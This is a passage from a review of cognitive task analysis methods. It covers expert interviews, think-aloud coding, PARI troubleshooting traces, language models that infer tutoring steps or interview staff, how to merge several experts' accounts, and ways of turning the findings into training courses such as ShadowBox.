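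In the simulation interview, the expert works through a ready-made scenario, which can be as simple as a page of text. For each major event, the interviewer asks what the expert would do, how they interpret the situation, which cues matter and what mistakes a novice might make. Several experts can respond to the same scenario, so the analyst can compare their answers directly, which isn't possible when each describes a different incident. The method also doesn't rely on memory of an event, but experts are predicting what they would do and may leave out the hesitations and mistakes of a real incident.

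The last part is a cognitive demands table, which combines the interview findings under four headings: the difficult element, why it is difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies that experts use. One entry concerns where to search after an explosion. Novices tend to start at the source and work outwards, as their training for most other incidents suggests. Experienced commanders start where people are most likely to be, and consult the building's chemical safety sheets to find where another explosion might occur.

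Militello and colleagues tested the applied CTA tools with 23 graduate students who knew nothing about the jobs they would study. Twelve interviewed fire commanders, and eleven interviewed Navy electronic warfare technicians, who analyse signals for threats. All the students attended a two-hour introduction. About half then took a six-hour workshop on the tools, while the others made up their own questions. Each student led one interview and observed another, then wrote a cognitive demands table, at least ten learning objectives and revisions to a training manual.

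In the tables from the applied CTA group, 93% of the items concerned thinking rather than facts or visible actions. A firefighting instructor judged 92% of that group's learning objectives accurate, but the figure for electronic warfare was only 54%. Militello and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar technical language caused many of the errors. The electronic warfare ratings are also shaky, because the two instructors agreed about the accuracy of 68% of the learning objectives and the importance of only 34% of the manual revisions. The researchers therefore used the ratings of the instructor with more sea experience.

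The students who made up their own questions did about as well. The groups were so small, and the people in them differed so much, that the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the tools. The comparison group had also learned in the introduction how to fill in a cognitive demands table, and some may have used its headings to plan their questions. Militello and colleagues accept that knowing what to look for may account for much of the success. If so, a course designer with only two hours might do nearly as well with the introduction and a blank table.

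Different interviewers may also produce different courses. The researchers tried to measure how far the students' tables overlapped, but gave up because they could not decide reliably whether, for example, "look of the smoke" matched "color and movement of smoke". After reading the tables informally, they thought most students had not identified the same demands. This may be partly because each student heard only two experts, while Militello and colleagues normally recommend three to five.

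In *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)*, the journal article that followed in 1998, Militello and Hutton describe the resulting materials as accurate and important for training. That description fits the firefighting results much better than the electronic warfare results. The tools still spread, and Militello lists 27 journal articles published between 2000 and 2022 that report using them.

### Memory and the choice of incidents

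Klein and MacGregor thought that people remembered critical incidents well even after a year or more, because the events were vivid and people had since thought about and discussed them. But discussion can change a memory as well as preserve it. A chief who has told the tanker story many times at the station may partly be remembering the story rather than the fire. He also knows how the fire ended, so he can easily overrate the cues that pointed to that outcome.

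The choice of incident introduces a different bias. Klein and MacGregor note that experts may choose events that are memorable for reasons unrelated to how often they happen, and that this effect is hard to gauge in an interview. They also say that experts enjoy telling the stories they are most proud of. The interviewer is looking for incidents in which experience made a difference, so these incidents can't be used to show that experience usually makes a difference. The questions about errors offset some of these biases if the officer noticed the error and is willing to talk about it.

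For teaching, the worst consequence is probably that nobody learns how often a cue is wrong. Suppose a commander remembers a fire at which smoke was sucked back through a doorway just before an explosion. The interviewer will record the cue, but not how often smoke did the same thing without an explosion, or how often fires exploded without that warning. A trainee needs a rough idea of both, which a collection of memorable fires can't provide.

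The best-known defence of the method's reliability is a 1998 review by Robert Hoffman, Beth Crandall and Nigel Shadbolt. As Militello summarises it, they cited studies in which people described an incident the same way three and five months after the first interview, and others in which independent coders agreed when they analysed the transcripts. They also cited Crandall's work with neonatal nurses, in which a separate group of nurses judged the reported cues to be accurate, useful and specific. Some of those cues did not appear in the existing training materials.

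The repeat interviews suggest that people don't make up a new story each time. But a mistaken story can be just as stable as a true one, and the first interview may have made it stick in the expert's memory, since the expert spent up to two hours putting the events in order. Agreement between coders shows that they read a transcript the same way, whether or not the expert remembered correctly. The nurses' approval is stronger evidence, because they could compare the findings with their own experience. Even so, they may have shared a mistaken belief with the nurses who were interviewed, much as Nisbett and Wilson's outside observers shared the participants' theories.

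A more demanding check is to build new cases from the cues and see whether experts do better on them than novices. Militello describes how a team at a children's hospital conducted 14 CDM interviews about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and used them to write simulated cases. Eighteen physicians then completed three sepsis cases each and recognised sepsis in 19 of the 54 attempts. The odds of recognising it were 2.6 times as high for experts as for novices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 13.8. The data are therefore also compatible with no difference, although Militello takes them as evidence that the experts were better. Even a clear difference would not have shown which cues the experts used.

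For a particular incident, the most direct check is a record made at the time. A recording of the radio traffic could show when the chief at the tanker fire asked for foam, and whether that was before or after he spoke to the driver. It would show that he had noticed the shape of the rupture only if he mentioned it on the radio.

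## Studying experts while they work

Radio traffic from a fire contains only what the commander had a reason to tell someone. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, point out that people at work keep most of their thoughts to themselves, often for good reason. A chess player who announced her plans would help her opponent, and a doctor who voiced every possible diagnosis would frighten the patient. To hear such thoughts, an analyst has to give the expert the same task somewhere private.

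In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed strong chess players positions from games they didn't know and asked them to choose a move while thinking aloud. Later researchers found that people who choose well in this setting also tend to do well in tournaments, so the exercise seems to use the same skill even without an opponent. Researchers can study doctors in much the same way by asking them to diagnose from written case notes. Air traffic controllers and psychotherapists are harder to study like this because they talk as they work and can't easily think aloud at the same time.

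### Thinking aloud

People who think aloud are supposed to voice their thoughts without explaining them. In a University of Edinburgh script for testing a website, the experimenter asks people to talk constantly, without planning what to say, and to "act as if you were alone, speaking to yourself loudly." The habit of explaining is so strong that Ericsson and Simon recommend a few warm-up problems, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. A recording of the calculation might go "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see", "seven twenty".

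Nobody could learn multiplication from these fragments, but an analyst who knows the method can follow how the person multiplied 36 by 24. Six times 4 is 24, so the person carries the 2. Six times 2, plus the 2, is 14, which makes 144, and 30 times 24 is 720. The fragments leave out the 6 and the 30. Analysts therefore work out beforehand the different ways to do a task, then see which one fits what the person said. To do this for a surgeon or a technician, the analyst first has to learn a good deal about the job.

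Researchers then divide the transcript into segments and code each one. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026), a study of students using a chemistry tutoring program, each segment contained everything a student said between one action in the program and the next. The researchers coded the segments for processing information, planning, carrying out a plan and realising that something was wrong. Two people coded the same 162 segments, found that they agreed well enough, and divided up the rest.

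The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of segments on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each coder finds planning in 20% of the segments, they would agree by chance on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is 0.84. In the chemistry study, kappa ranged from 0.77 for carrying out a plan to 1.00 for realising errors.

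Coding by hand is slow, which is one reason such studies used to have only a few participants. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, recorded 640 people as they played the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. The researchers wanted to map each player's search. For example, someone who has 2, 4, 6 and 8 and says "four minus two is two" moves to a new position with 2, 6 and 8. Two of the researchers coded 50 trials by hand and took about ten minutes over each, although a trial lasted three minutes at most. At that speed, all 4,947 usable trials would have taken 816 hours. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coded them in under two hours for $74.

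The two human coders' maps matched each other more closely than the model's maps matched theirs. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from 2024, and a current one would probably do better. But arithmetic is also an easy case because the game has only four operations to recognise, whereas someone coding a surgeon's speech has to decide what counts as a cue. No coder can do much with silence either, and Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of their 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the game, even though a voice detector had reminded quiet players to keep talking.

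### When talking changes the performance

Ericsson and Simon predicted that thinking aloud would slow people down but otherwise leave their performance unchanged, while explaining their thoughts would change it. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011), a meta-analysis that Ericsson co-wrote, supports these predictions. Across 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, the correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence. All the reporting procedures tended to make people slower.

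The Game of 24 results fit this fairly well. People who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, compared with 53% for people who worked on the same problems in silence, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who thought aloud took about seven seconds longer, and both groups found the same problems hard.

However, an average near zero can hide opposite effects in different tasks. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when they added three three-digit numbers in their heads. It raised accuracy by 20 points when they chose the better of two gambles, such as a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30. Ericsson and Simon had warned about tasks like addition, because talking competes with the partial sums for space in short-term memory. Their theory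 does not explain the improvement with the gambles.

Only six students did each task while thinking aloud, so these figures are rough. Still, an analyst can easily check for the problem by having the expert do a few similar cases in silence and comparing the results.

If experts work more carefully when they explain themselves, the careful version may be the better one to teach in a course. But Ericsson and Simon also argue that explaining pushes people towards orderly strategies that are easier to communicate, so an analyst could record a method that no expert uses under pressure.

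### PARI

A technician who is thinking aloud may say which pin to test next without saying why. In a PARI interview, the analyst asks for the reason. *A Procedural Guide to Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hall, Gott and Pokorny, 1995) describes this nine-stage method, which grew out of studies of more than 200 Air Force technicians.

1. Choose the experts. Among 25 to 30 technicians, usually only one or two qualify. They have eight to ten years' experience on average and still repair equipment themselves. A project needs six to eight, so the researchers may have to visit several bases.
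2. Agree on the training focus. The experts pick out the tasks that require difficult decisions or have no reliable set procedure.
3. List the possible faults. Each expert writes a list, pairs of experts merge their lists, and the group sorts the faults by the knowledge needed to find them. In one aircraft electronics job this produced 15 categories.
4. Design a problem for each category. The expert chooses a specific fault, writes down the symptoms that a technician would see, and keeps the cause secret from the other experts.
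5. Solve it oneself. The designer works through the problem with the analyst, to anticipate the results that other people will ask for.
6. Have another expert solve it.
7. Review the problems. The experts judge whether the set represents the job and rate how useful and how hard to learn each skill is.
8. Have novices and intermediate technicians solve the same problems.
9. Ask independent experts to review the set.

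In the sixth stage, the expert who designed the problem plays the part of the equipment. The solver names an action, and the analyst asks why. The designer then gives the result, and the analyst asks the solver what it means, which parts are now ruled out, and which are still suspect. The solver also sketches the relevant part of the circuit at each step. If the solver proposes something nobody would do in a real workshop, the designer is supposed to object.

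This arrangement removes a weakness of interviews about past incidents, in which the expert already knows the outcome. Hall and colleagues found that experts consider a much wider range of causes when they don't know where the fault is, and so reveal more of what they know.

### A worked fault

In one of the problems, a technician is testing a box of electronics removed from a jet. A cable and an adapter connect the box to a large test station. The test fails at the step where the station reads a resistor that identifies the box. The cause is a pushed-in pin in a connector at the back of one of the station's own drawers. The expert looking for the fault starts with the box and the adapter because they are easier to check than the station.

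His full solution has nine steps. Three of them are consultations of the manuals, and the table gives the other six in simplified language.

| Reason (precursor) | Action | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| See whether the identifying resistor is good | Unplug the box and measure the resistance between two of its pins | 1.55 megohms | The fault is in the adapter, its cable or the station |
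| Check the adapter's internal wiring | Run the functional test for the adapter | Voltage tests pass, but every resistance test fails | The fault is in the station, because no part of the adapter is common to all the resistance tests |
| Make sure the station's meter works, since it does all the resistance tests | Run the test for the meter | Voltage passes, resistance fails | Suspect the meter, its input/output card or the selector card that connects it to the circuit |
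| Find out whether the signal gets as far as the selector card | Disconnect the meter and measure at the station's access panel | Within limits | Everything before the selector card is good |
| Look for a break inside the selector card | Measure from the panel to the card's output connectors | 1 kilohm through each | The card's relays are closing as they should |
| Check the path from the card back to the meter | Measure from the card's connectors to the meter | On unplugging a cable, he finds its centre conductor pushed in | Problem solved |

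The trace still omits some things a trainee needs to know, such as what reading a bad resistor would have given, so the analyst goes through it again with the expert in five "rehashes". The expert checks the record, names other results that could have occurred at each step and what they would have meant, suggests other actions, suggests other parts to investigate, and finally groups the actions by purpose. He also rates the alternative actions and parts against his original choices on a seven-point scale and explains his ratings.

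The rehashes supplied the missing detail about the resistor. The expert said that a reading of 1,999.9 kilohms would have meant it was bad. He rated replacing the resistor straight away as much worse than measuring it, because replacement takes time and a technician should first confirm the fault. But the test station's error message had suggested replacing it, and a novice might well do so. He also said that it would have been much better to test the adapter before the resistor. That is the normal order, but in this problem the testing had started partway through the sequence, so he had gone straight to the box. A course designer who copied the original trace would have taught an order that the expert thought was wrong.

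A novice working on the same problem ran the same adapter test and got the same result. He concluded that the adapter was bad because the test was meant to find adapter faults. The expert knew that the resistance tests checked separate wires, and that so many wires were unlikely to have broken at once. Tutoring programs such as the Air Force's Sherlock, which came from analyses of this kind, had to teach that sort of reasoning.

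Questioning people during the task, as PARI does, reduces forgetting, but it may also make experts more systematic than they are in the workshop. PARI asks for the reason behind every action, which is a request to explain, and the meta-analysis suggests that such requests improve performance. Hall and colleagues say that questioning during the task avoids the speculation that Nisbett and Wilson found in after-the-fact reports, but a technician who swaps a card out of habit still has to come up with a reason. Some novices, though, were willing to say that they were only doing what the computer had told them.

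The interview also takes place without the equipment. In the last step, the expert "saw" the pushed-in conductor only because the other expert told him it was there. If experts use a cue without being aware of it, such as a connector that feels slightly loose, whoever designs the problem is unlikely to think of including it.

### What observation, interviews and thinking aloud each miss

Someone who only watched the expert and the novice test the adapter would have seen them do the same thing. Hall and colleagues found that experts and novices generally differed little in the procedures they knew. The experts were better at choosing when to use a procedure and at interpreting its results, neither of which an observer can see.

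The case for observation is stronger when the skill is physical. Skinner, Diller and colleagues (2018), in *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring*, warn that existing methods, including CTA, may not capture enough detail to build a computer tutor for robotic surgery, which combines thinking with perception and movement. They suggest adding objective measurements. For example, one study of surgeons pulling on tissue compared their ratings of its consistency with the peak forces applied to it, and found a logarithmic relationship. Measurements like this could help the colonoscopy teachers describe how much force is too much, since a simulator can reproduce a force that a surgeon can't put into words.

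Interviews are good for learning which cues experts use in rare situations, which an observer might wait years to see. Hall and colleagues reprint part of an interview about chemical spills, in which the expert is asked how to tell what the substance is. The expert replies that smell sometimes identifies it, that colour is less reliable because of dyes, and that oil forms a silvery film on water. The reprinted answers give no numbers for how far to trust each cue, but the computer rules based on the interview give the smell of gasoline a certainty of 0.9 and a pungent, choking smell a certainty of 0.7 as a sign of hydrochloric acid.

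To compare the techniques fairly, researchers would need the same experts to work on equivalent cases under each one. Russo and colleagues did something similar with their students, who thought aloud on one kind of problem and reported their thoughts afterwards on others. For the later reports, the students saw their answers, the original problem or a replay of their eye movements. Although they reported immediately after each problem, they forgot or made up a substantial amount in all four tasks. However, the researchers judged these reports against the think-aloud recordings, and thinking aloud had itself changed accuracy in two of the tasks.

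The colonoscopy study suggests the opposite, because the surgeons supplied many of the missing steps only afterwards, when an investigator who had seen the tapes questioned them. But the surgeons were explaining to a resident while steering a scope, which is not what Ericsson and Simon mean by thinking aloud. The investigator could also ask about anything on the tape that the surgeon had not mentioned.

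How much experts can say while working probably depends on the task too. According to Ericsson and Simon, experts who think aloud voice planning, evaluation and reasoning, so these have not become automatic. Choosing a chess move consists largely of such thoughts, whereas much of a colonoscopy is movement. When an expert falls silent, the analyst can mark the place in the recording and ask about it right after the task, while the expert may still remember.

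### Steps inferred by a language model

An analyst can also work from a record of what experts did, without asking them questions. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4o do this for maths tutoring. Their material came from *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, for which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 700 exchanges between tutors and children in the first to fifth grades. Each exchange ended with a child's mistake and the tutor's reply, and Wang and colleagues asked expert teachers how they would have replied instead.

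Wang and colleagues had also used CTA interviews with four expert tutors to build a three-step model of the tutors' decisions: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues compared this model with eight steps that GPT-4o generated from 320 of the exchanges: identify the mistake, acknowledge the student's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give a corrective example, encourage another attempt, check understanding, and end with praise.

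The novices were adults recruited online who had no experience of tutoring maths. Each group read one set of steps or none, looked at three example replies by experts, then wrote replies to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o marked every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The gap in the table is the expert's average mark minus the novice's for the same mistake.

| Guidance | Novices | Gap to experts (points) |
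|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Three steps from expert interviews | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without any exchanges | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the exchanges, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the exchanges, without a limit | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices with the eight steps did about as well as the experts. They scored 0.52 points higher than novices with the interview steps, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. This is a difference in marks, so it isn't comparable with an effect size such as Hedges's g.

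Most of the advantage was in caring, with a difference of 0.82 points. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. About 60% of the replies from the eight-step group opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% from the group whose steps GPT-4o had written without any exchanges.

Cho and colleagues argue that the results support Polanyi because GPT-4o recovered knowledge that the experts had but could not articulate. This seems too strong. An expert tutor could surely have told an interviewer to praise a child's effort, and the interview model does include "Encourage the student", though only as one of about ten strategies under the second step. The interview model is a set of categories for describing a reply, while GPT-4o's list gives a novice instructions for writing one. This difference in format may explain much of GPT-4o's advantage,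 since the advantage disappeared when GPT-4o had to fit what it found in the exchanges into three steps.

General advice also worked surprisingly well. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, using various kinds of guidance. Its replies got about the same overall marks with tips for tutors in any subject, taken from two university websites, as with the eight steps. Replies based on the eight steps scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on usefulness, which is some evidence that the exchanges contributed something specific to maths, but those based on the general tips offset this by scoring higher on caring.

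The list also has few decision points. It doesn't specify when a tutor should explain the concept and when a question would be enough, and a good tutor presumably doesn't do all eight things every time a child makes a mistake. The interview model at least begins with a judgment about whether the child guessed, was careless or misunderstood, although it doesn't match strategies to errors. The "behaviour" behind GPT-4o's steps was what experts said they would write in reply to a printed exchange, which is closer to a simulation interview than to a record of tutors at work.

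Another concern is that GPT-4o both wrote the steps and marked the results. Cho and colleagues had a second model, Grok 4 Fast, mark the replies again, and the pattern was similar. They also asked eight experienced human tutors to rate a sample. The tutors' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which matters more for learning. No child saw any of the novices' replies, so the study can't show whether children learn more maths from the better-rated ones.

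Cho and colleagues repeated the experiment without novices, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models from autumn 2025. Steps from the exchanges again led to better replies than steps from the interviews. But steps that the newer models wrote without seeing any exchanges did about as well, so these models may already have had most of the tutoring knowledge that the record could provide. An older and weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, did worse with its own steps than with the experts' steps. The researchers did not give the newer models' steps to novices. There is also a great deal of published advice on teaching primary-school maths, and a record of experts at work might add more in a trade with few textbooks.

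### AI interviewers

A language model can also question people. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini et al., 2025) describes one built to find out what a company's data table means. It starts with the table's name and column headings, questions an employee, rewrites its description of the table, scores the description out of ten and lists what is missing. It then decides whether to ask the same person another question or move on. It usually begins with junior staff, but if somebody mentions a colleague who may know more, it questions that colleague next.

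The system acquired complete knowledge of the table in 94.9% of 864 simulated runs. It could often do so without speaking to the one specialist who had known everything at the start, by piecing together facts from colleagues. But the employees were language models too, and the researchers had supplied them with the facts. None of them had a skill that had become automatic with practice. The "tacit" knowledge was mostly information that nobody had written down, such as what a column contained or which variables were useful, and an employee who knew it could state it.

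Asking colleagues would also work less well for a skill, because a surgeon's colleagues may know that she is good at judging resistance without being able to judge it themselves. The system could detect that its questioning was incomplete because some column headings were still unexplained. An AI interviewer would have had no such list for the colonoscopy teachers, and might have rated their incomplete accounts highly and moved on.

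## Combining experts' accounts and building a course from them

An analyst who can't tell whether one surgeon's account is complete can interview another surgeon. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 studies of surgical courses based on CTA. Only seven described how the researchers obtained the experts' knowledge, and in all seven they interviewed more than one expert. Several experts give a more complete account than one, but they also disagree, so someone has to decide whose account to trust.

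### Choosing the experts

Organisations often nominate experts for their years of service. Klein, Borders and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive skills training*, warn that such people may lack the skill the course is supposed to teach. They learned this while building a course for the US military on dealing with civilians without antagonising them. The panel began with eight people who had extensive combat experience overseas, but the researchers dropped five who had little experience of working cooperatively with civilians and relied on intimidation.

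A record of results is a better guide to expertise than rank or years of experience. For technicians this might be the share of faults they find at the first attempt, and for surgeons the complication rate, adjusted for how ill their patients were. Many jobs have no such record. Klein and colleagues say that their clients often can't easily identify who is doing the job well, so analysts rely on the opinions of coworkers and supervisors. Analysts should at least tell the people nominating experts which skill to look for.

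When researchers have no results to judge experts by, their choice of experts can also determine what the course teaches. The researchers dropped the five because their answers didn't fit an approach based on gaining civilians' trust, which had emerged from earlier interviews with 41 police officers and military personnel. That was probably sensible, but the three who remained were bound to favour building trust.

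### How many experts

In *Percentage of Procedural Knowledge Acquired as a Function of the Number of Experts*, Chao and Salvendy (1994) recorded six expert programmers working on troubleshooting tasks and asked them to explain what they had done. The table compares the most any one programmer could explain with what all six explained between them.

| Task | Best single expert | All six together | Average gain from each of the other five |
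|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 41% | 87% | 9 points |
| Debugging | 53% | 88% | 7 points |
| Interpretation | 29% | 62% | 7 points |

A simple model shows why the gain should shrink with each new expert. Suppose each expert reports a share p of the steps, and that whether one expert mentions a step has no bearing on whether another does. The chance that all n experts omit a given step is (1 − p)ⁿ, so together they report

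coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each expert independently has a 44% chance of reporting any given step, close to the share surgeons recalled unprompted in the cricothyrotomy interviews, three experts together would report about 82% of the steps (1 − 0.56³). A fourth expert would add about 8 percentage points, and a sixth only about 2.

Experts probably don't omit steps independently, because the steps that are automatic for one surgeon are likely to be automatic for the next. Suppose half the steps are easy to report and each expert mentions 78% of them, while the other half are largely automatic and each expert mentions 10%. The average is still 44%, but coverage rises much more slowly as more experts are interviewed.

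| Experts | Omissions independent | Half the steps hard to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 69% | 57% |
| 3 | 82% | 63% |
| 4 | 90% | 67% |
| 5 | 94% | 70% |
| 6 | 97% | 73% |

In the right-hand column, three experts together have reported 99% of the easy steps but only 27% of the hard ones. Analysts commonly stop interviewing when new experts add little. Here the fifth and sixth experts add about 3 percentage points each, so the list looks nearly finished even though more than a quarter of the steps are missing.

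The programmers' results fit this pattern but don't prove it. If all six had explained as much as the best of them, the formula would predict combined totals of 96%, 99% and 87%, well above the observed totals. But the others explained less, and six independent experts who averaged 29%, 30% and 15% would produce the observed totals without any shared blind spots.

Three to five experts therefore seems a reasonable number to interview. After that, an analyst would probably learn more from another technique, such as questioning one of the experts as they watch a film of the task, than from a sixth interview. Choosing experts who trained in different places may also help, since they are less likely to share blind spots.

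### Merging and checking the accounts

Analysts usually write up each expert's account separately before combining them. If the experts talk first, the junior ones may defer to the senior one, and nobody will know what they would have said alone. Once the accounts are written, the analyst can ask each expert to review a colleague's. The analyst then merges the accounts and has the group check the result, as with the cricothyrotomy list.

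Three of the seven surgical studies that described their methods used a modified Delphi procedure, in which experts rate the items anonymously over several rounds. In a typical version, each surgeon scores every proposed step from 1 to 5 for how much a trainee needs it, and gives reasons. A coordinator returns an anonymous summary of the scores and reasons, and the surgeons score the steps again. The rounds continue until the scores settle. Steps stay on the list if they pass a threshold fixed beforehand, such as a 4 or 5 from 80% of the group. Edwards and colleagues describe the other four studies as reaching agreement through repeated document reviews or discussion.

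Anonymity protects a junior surgeon's opinion, but the procedure still favours what most of the group already believes. A step that only one of six surgeons mentions may be a personal habit or an automatic step that all six perform but only one noticed. A vote doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, but the analyst can find out more by asking the other five whether they do it, or by looking for it in films of their operations.

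None of these checks will recover a step that every expert takes for granted. A novice can help find it, because they have no experience to fill the gap. The analyst gives the merged procedure to someone who has the skills the course will assume, and watches for the point where they stop, guess or do something dangerous. If the task is surgery, the trial should use a simulator. Testing with one or two people will reveal the worst omissions, but it won't show whether the course works.

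### When good experts differ

Four mechanics have to rank what to do about a stiff wheel nut.

| Option | Mechanics 1 and 2 | Mechanics 3 and 4 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean harder on the wrench | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Apply penetrating oil and wait | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fetch a longer wrench | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Call a tow truck | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

Oil comes out best on average, although none of the four mechanics put it first. By asking why they disagree, the analyst may find that mechanics 1 and 2 pictured a nut with sharp corners, while the other two pictured one that was already rounding off. A trainee needs to know that the right choice depends on the state of the corners, and the average doesn't show this.

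A disagreement between experts is a good reason to go back to them. Often they have assumed different circumstances, and that difference is a cue the analyst hadn't recorded. Sometimes they have different priorities. One fire officer may accept more risk to a crew than another would to save a building, and the course should then present this as a choice rather than as a fact about fires. Or one of them may be wrong, which the analyst can settle only with evidence about results.

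In fields such as child protection, where much depends on personal style, Klein and colleagues found it helpful to bring the experts together for a discussion. Experts who differed over details could often agree on a principle, such as keeping children with family members where possible. Klein and colleagues also connect the experts' advice to research and policy. However, a principle is easier to agree on partly because it is less specific. In the hard cases, it isn't clear whether staying with the family is possible.

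### From a decision point to a lesson

The table of cognitive demands that Militello and colleagues developed contains much of what a lesson needs, including the cues and the common errors. A lesson also needs a rule that works in more than one case, the reason for it, and something to practise on. The adapter test from the PARI interviews shows how to combine these parts in a lesson.

| Part of the lesson | Content |
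|---|---|
| Cue | The voltage tests pass, but every resistance test fails |
| Rule | When all the tests of one kind fail, suspect something that they share |
| Reason | The resistance tests check separate wires in the adapter, and so many wires are unlikely to break at once |
| Common novice error | Blaming the adapter, because the test is meant to find adapter faults |
| Practice case | The trainee sees a new set of test results and says what to check next, and why |

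The expert said only that no part of the adapter was common to all the resistance tests. The analyst had to turn this into a general rule, and could easily have made it too narrow ("suspect the station when this adapter fails") or too broad ("suspect the station when tests fail"). The practice cases guard against both mistakes. In one, a single resistance test fails and the rest pass, so it is sensible to suspect a broken wire in the adapter, and a trainee who has only memorised "it's the station" will get the case wrong. In another, the technician is testing different equipment and every voltage test fails.

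The reason behind the rule matters because conditions change. A technician who knows why the rule works can see that it would fail if all the wires ran through one damaged plug.

### Whole tasks with guidance

A course could teach such lessons one after another and leave trainees to put them together on the job. The Dutch educational psychologist Jeroen van Merriënboer argued that they often can't, and in 1997 set out a design built around whole tasks. It has four components:

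- Learning tasks: realistic problems that the trainee works through from beginning to end, arranged from simple to complex.
- Supportive information: how the system works and how experts approach its problems, available before and during the tasks.
- Just-in-time information: instructions for routine steps, given at the moment the trainee needs them and gradually withdrawn.
- Part-task practice: drills for the few routine steps that must become fast and automatic.

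The results of a CTA divide naturally among the components. The experts' decisions and reasons belong mostly in the supportive information, and the routine actions in the just-in-time instructions. The hard cases from the interviews become learning tasks.

The main difficulty is that a realistic task can overwhelm a beginner. Nadolski, Kirschner and colleagues, in *A Model for Optimizing Step Size of Learning Tasks*, point out that traditional ways of simplifying such tasks make them less authentic. In their version of the design, CTA comes first. The analyst identifies a systematic approach to the problem, breaks the skill into its parts and works out what makes a task complex. The designer then uses this analysis to sequence the steps and add worked examples.

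A course on the test station might begin with faults that affect only one component. For the first fault, trainees study an expert's complete solution, with the reason for each action and the meaning of each result. For the second, they get the first half of a solution and finish it. They solve the third with a list of questions, such as "What do the failed tests have in common?", and the fourth alone. If they have forgotten how to measure the resistance between two pins, the instructions appear when they reach that step. The course then moves to harder faults, starting again with a complete solution. Trainees work on finding faults from the first hour, although at first they mostly follow an expert's reasoning.

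Designers disagree about how much of that thinking trainees should do unaided. In *An Analysis of the Failure of Electronic Media and Discovery-Based Learning*, Clark, Yates and colleagues (2010) argue for guiding trainees rather than having them discover the method themselves. Van Merriënboer's design uses realistic problems, as discovery learning does, but shows trainees a good solution before asking them to produce one.

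### ShadowBox

ShadowBox reverses that order by having trainees commit to an answer before they see the experts' answer. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed the method in 2008 to prepare firefighters for unusual events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes the procedure and its early trials.

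1. A small panel of experts works through a scenario. At each decision point, they rank a few options, typically three to six, and write down their reasons.
2. The designer combines the rankings and reasons. If a disagreement remains after discussion, the designer adds a minority view.
3. A trainee reads the same scenario, ranks the same options and writes down reasons in a small box, which forces the trainee to be selective.
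4. The trainee sees the panel's ranking and reasons, and writes down what the experts noticed that he or she had missed.

Trainees enjoy trying to match the ranking, but Klein and Borders expect the learning to come from comparing the reasons. They cite a study by Benjamin Bloom and Lois Broder (1950), who gave struggling college students transcripts of successful students thinking aloud during multiple-choice tests. The struggling students had to work out the difference for themselves, and their scores improved.

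The questions can be about goals, cues or missing information as well as actions. When Klein and Borders' team asked child protection workers what they would do, the workers tried to follow the guidelines. Questions about which cues to watch showed a much clearer difference between the highly skilled workers and the rest than questions about actions did.

An older exercise, the tactical decision game, also presents a scenario, but players write orders in their own words. Experts then debate the orders. Biggs and Anderson (2025) explain in *Using Tactical Decision Games* that such judgments are hard to turn into scores or structured feedback. ShadowBox solves this with fixed options and needs no expert in the room. Klein and Borders nevertheless believe, without data, that the older game teaches better in a small group with a skilled leader, whom many organisations don't have.

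Some courses bring back group discussion. NDMA's *CTA in E/Affect* (2023), a collection of success stories from an association of CTA practitioners, describes a child welfare course based on 15 CDM interviews. The designers wrote 23 scenarios, and groups of 8 to 12 workers discussed every decision point. Klein and colleagues found that many clients wanted such discussions, which meant training people to lead them.

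### How well trainees learn to match the panel

In Hintze's trial, 29 recently promoted fire lieutenants worked through four scenarios in a day, and 14 of them saw the experts' answers. On the last scenario, those 14 scored 86.9 for agreement with the panel, and the other 15 scored 73.6. If the reported test compares just these two groups, the effect size is about 1.4. Hintze didn't adjust for starting scores, so some of the gap may have existed beforehand. He also led the discussions himself.

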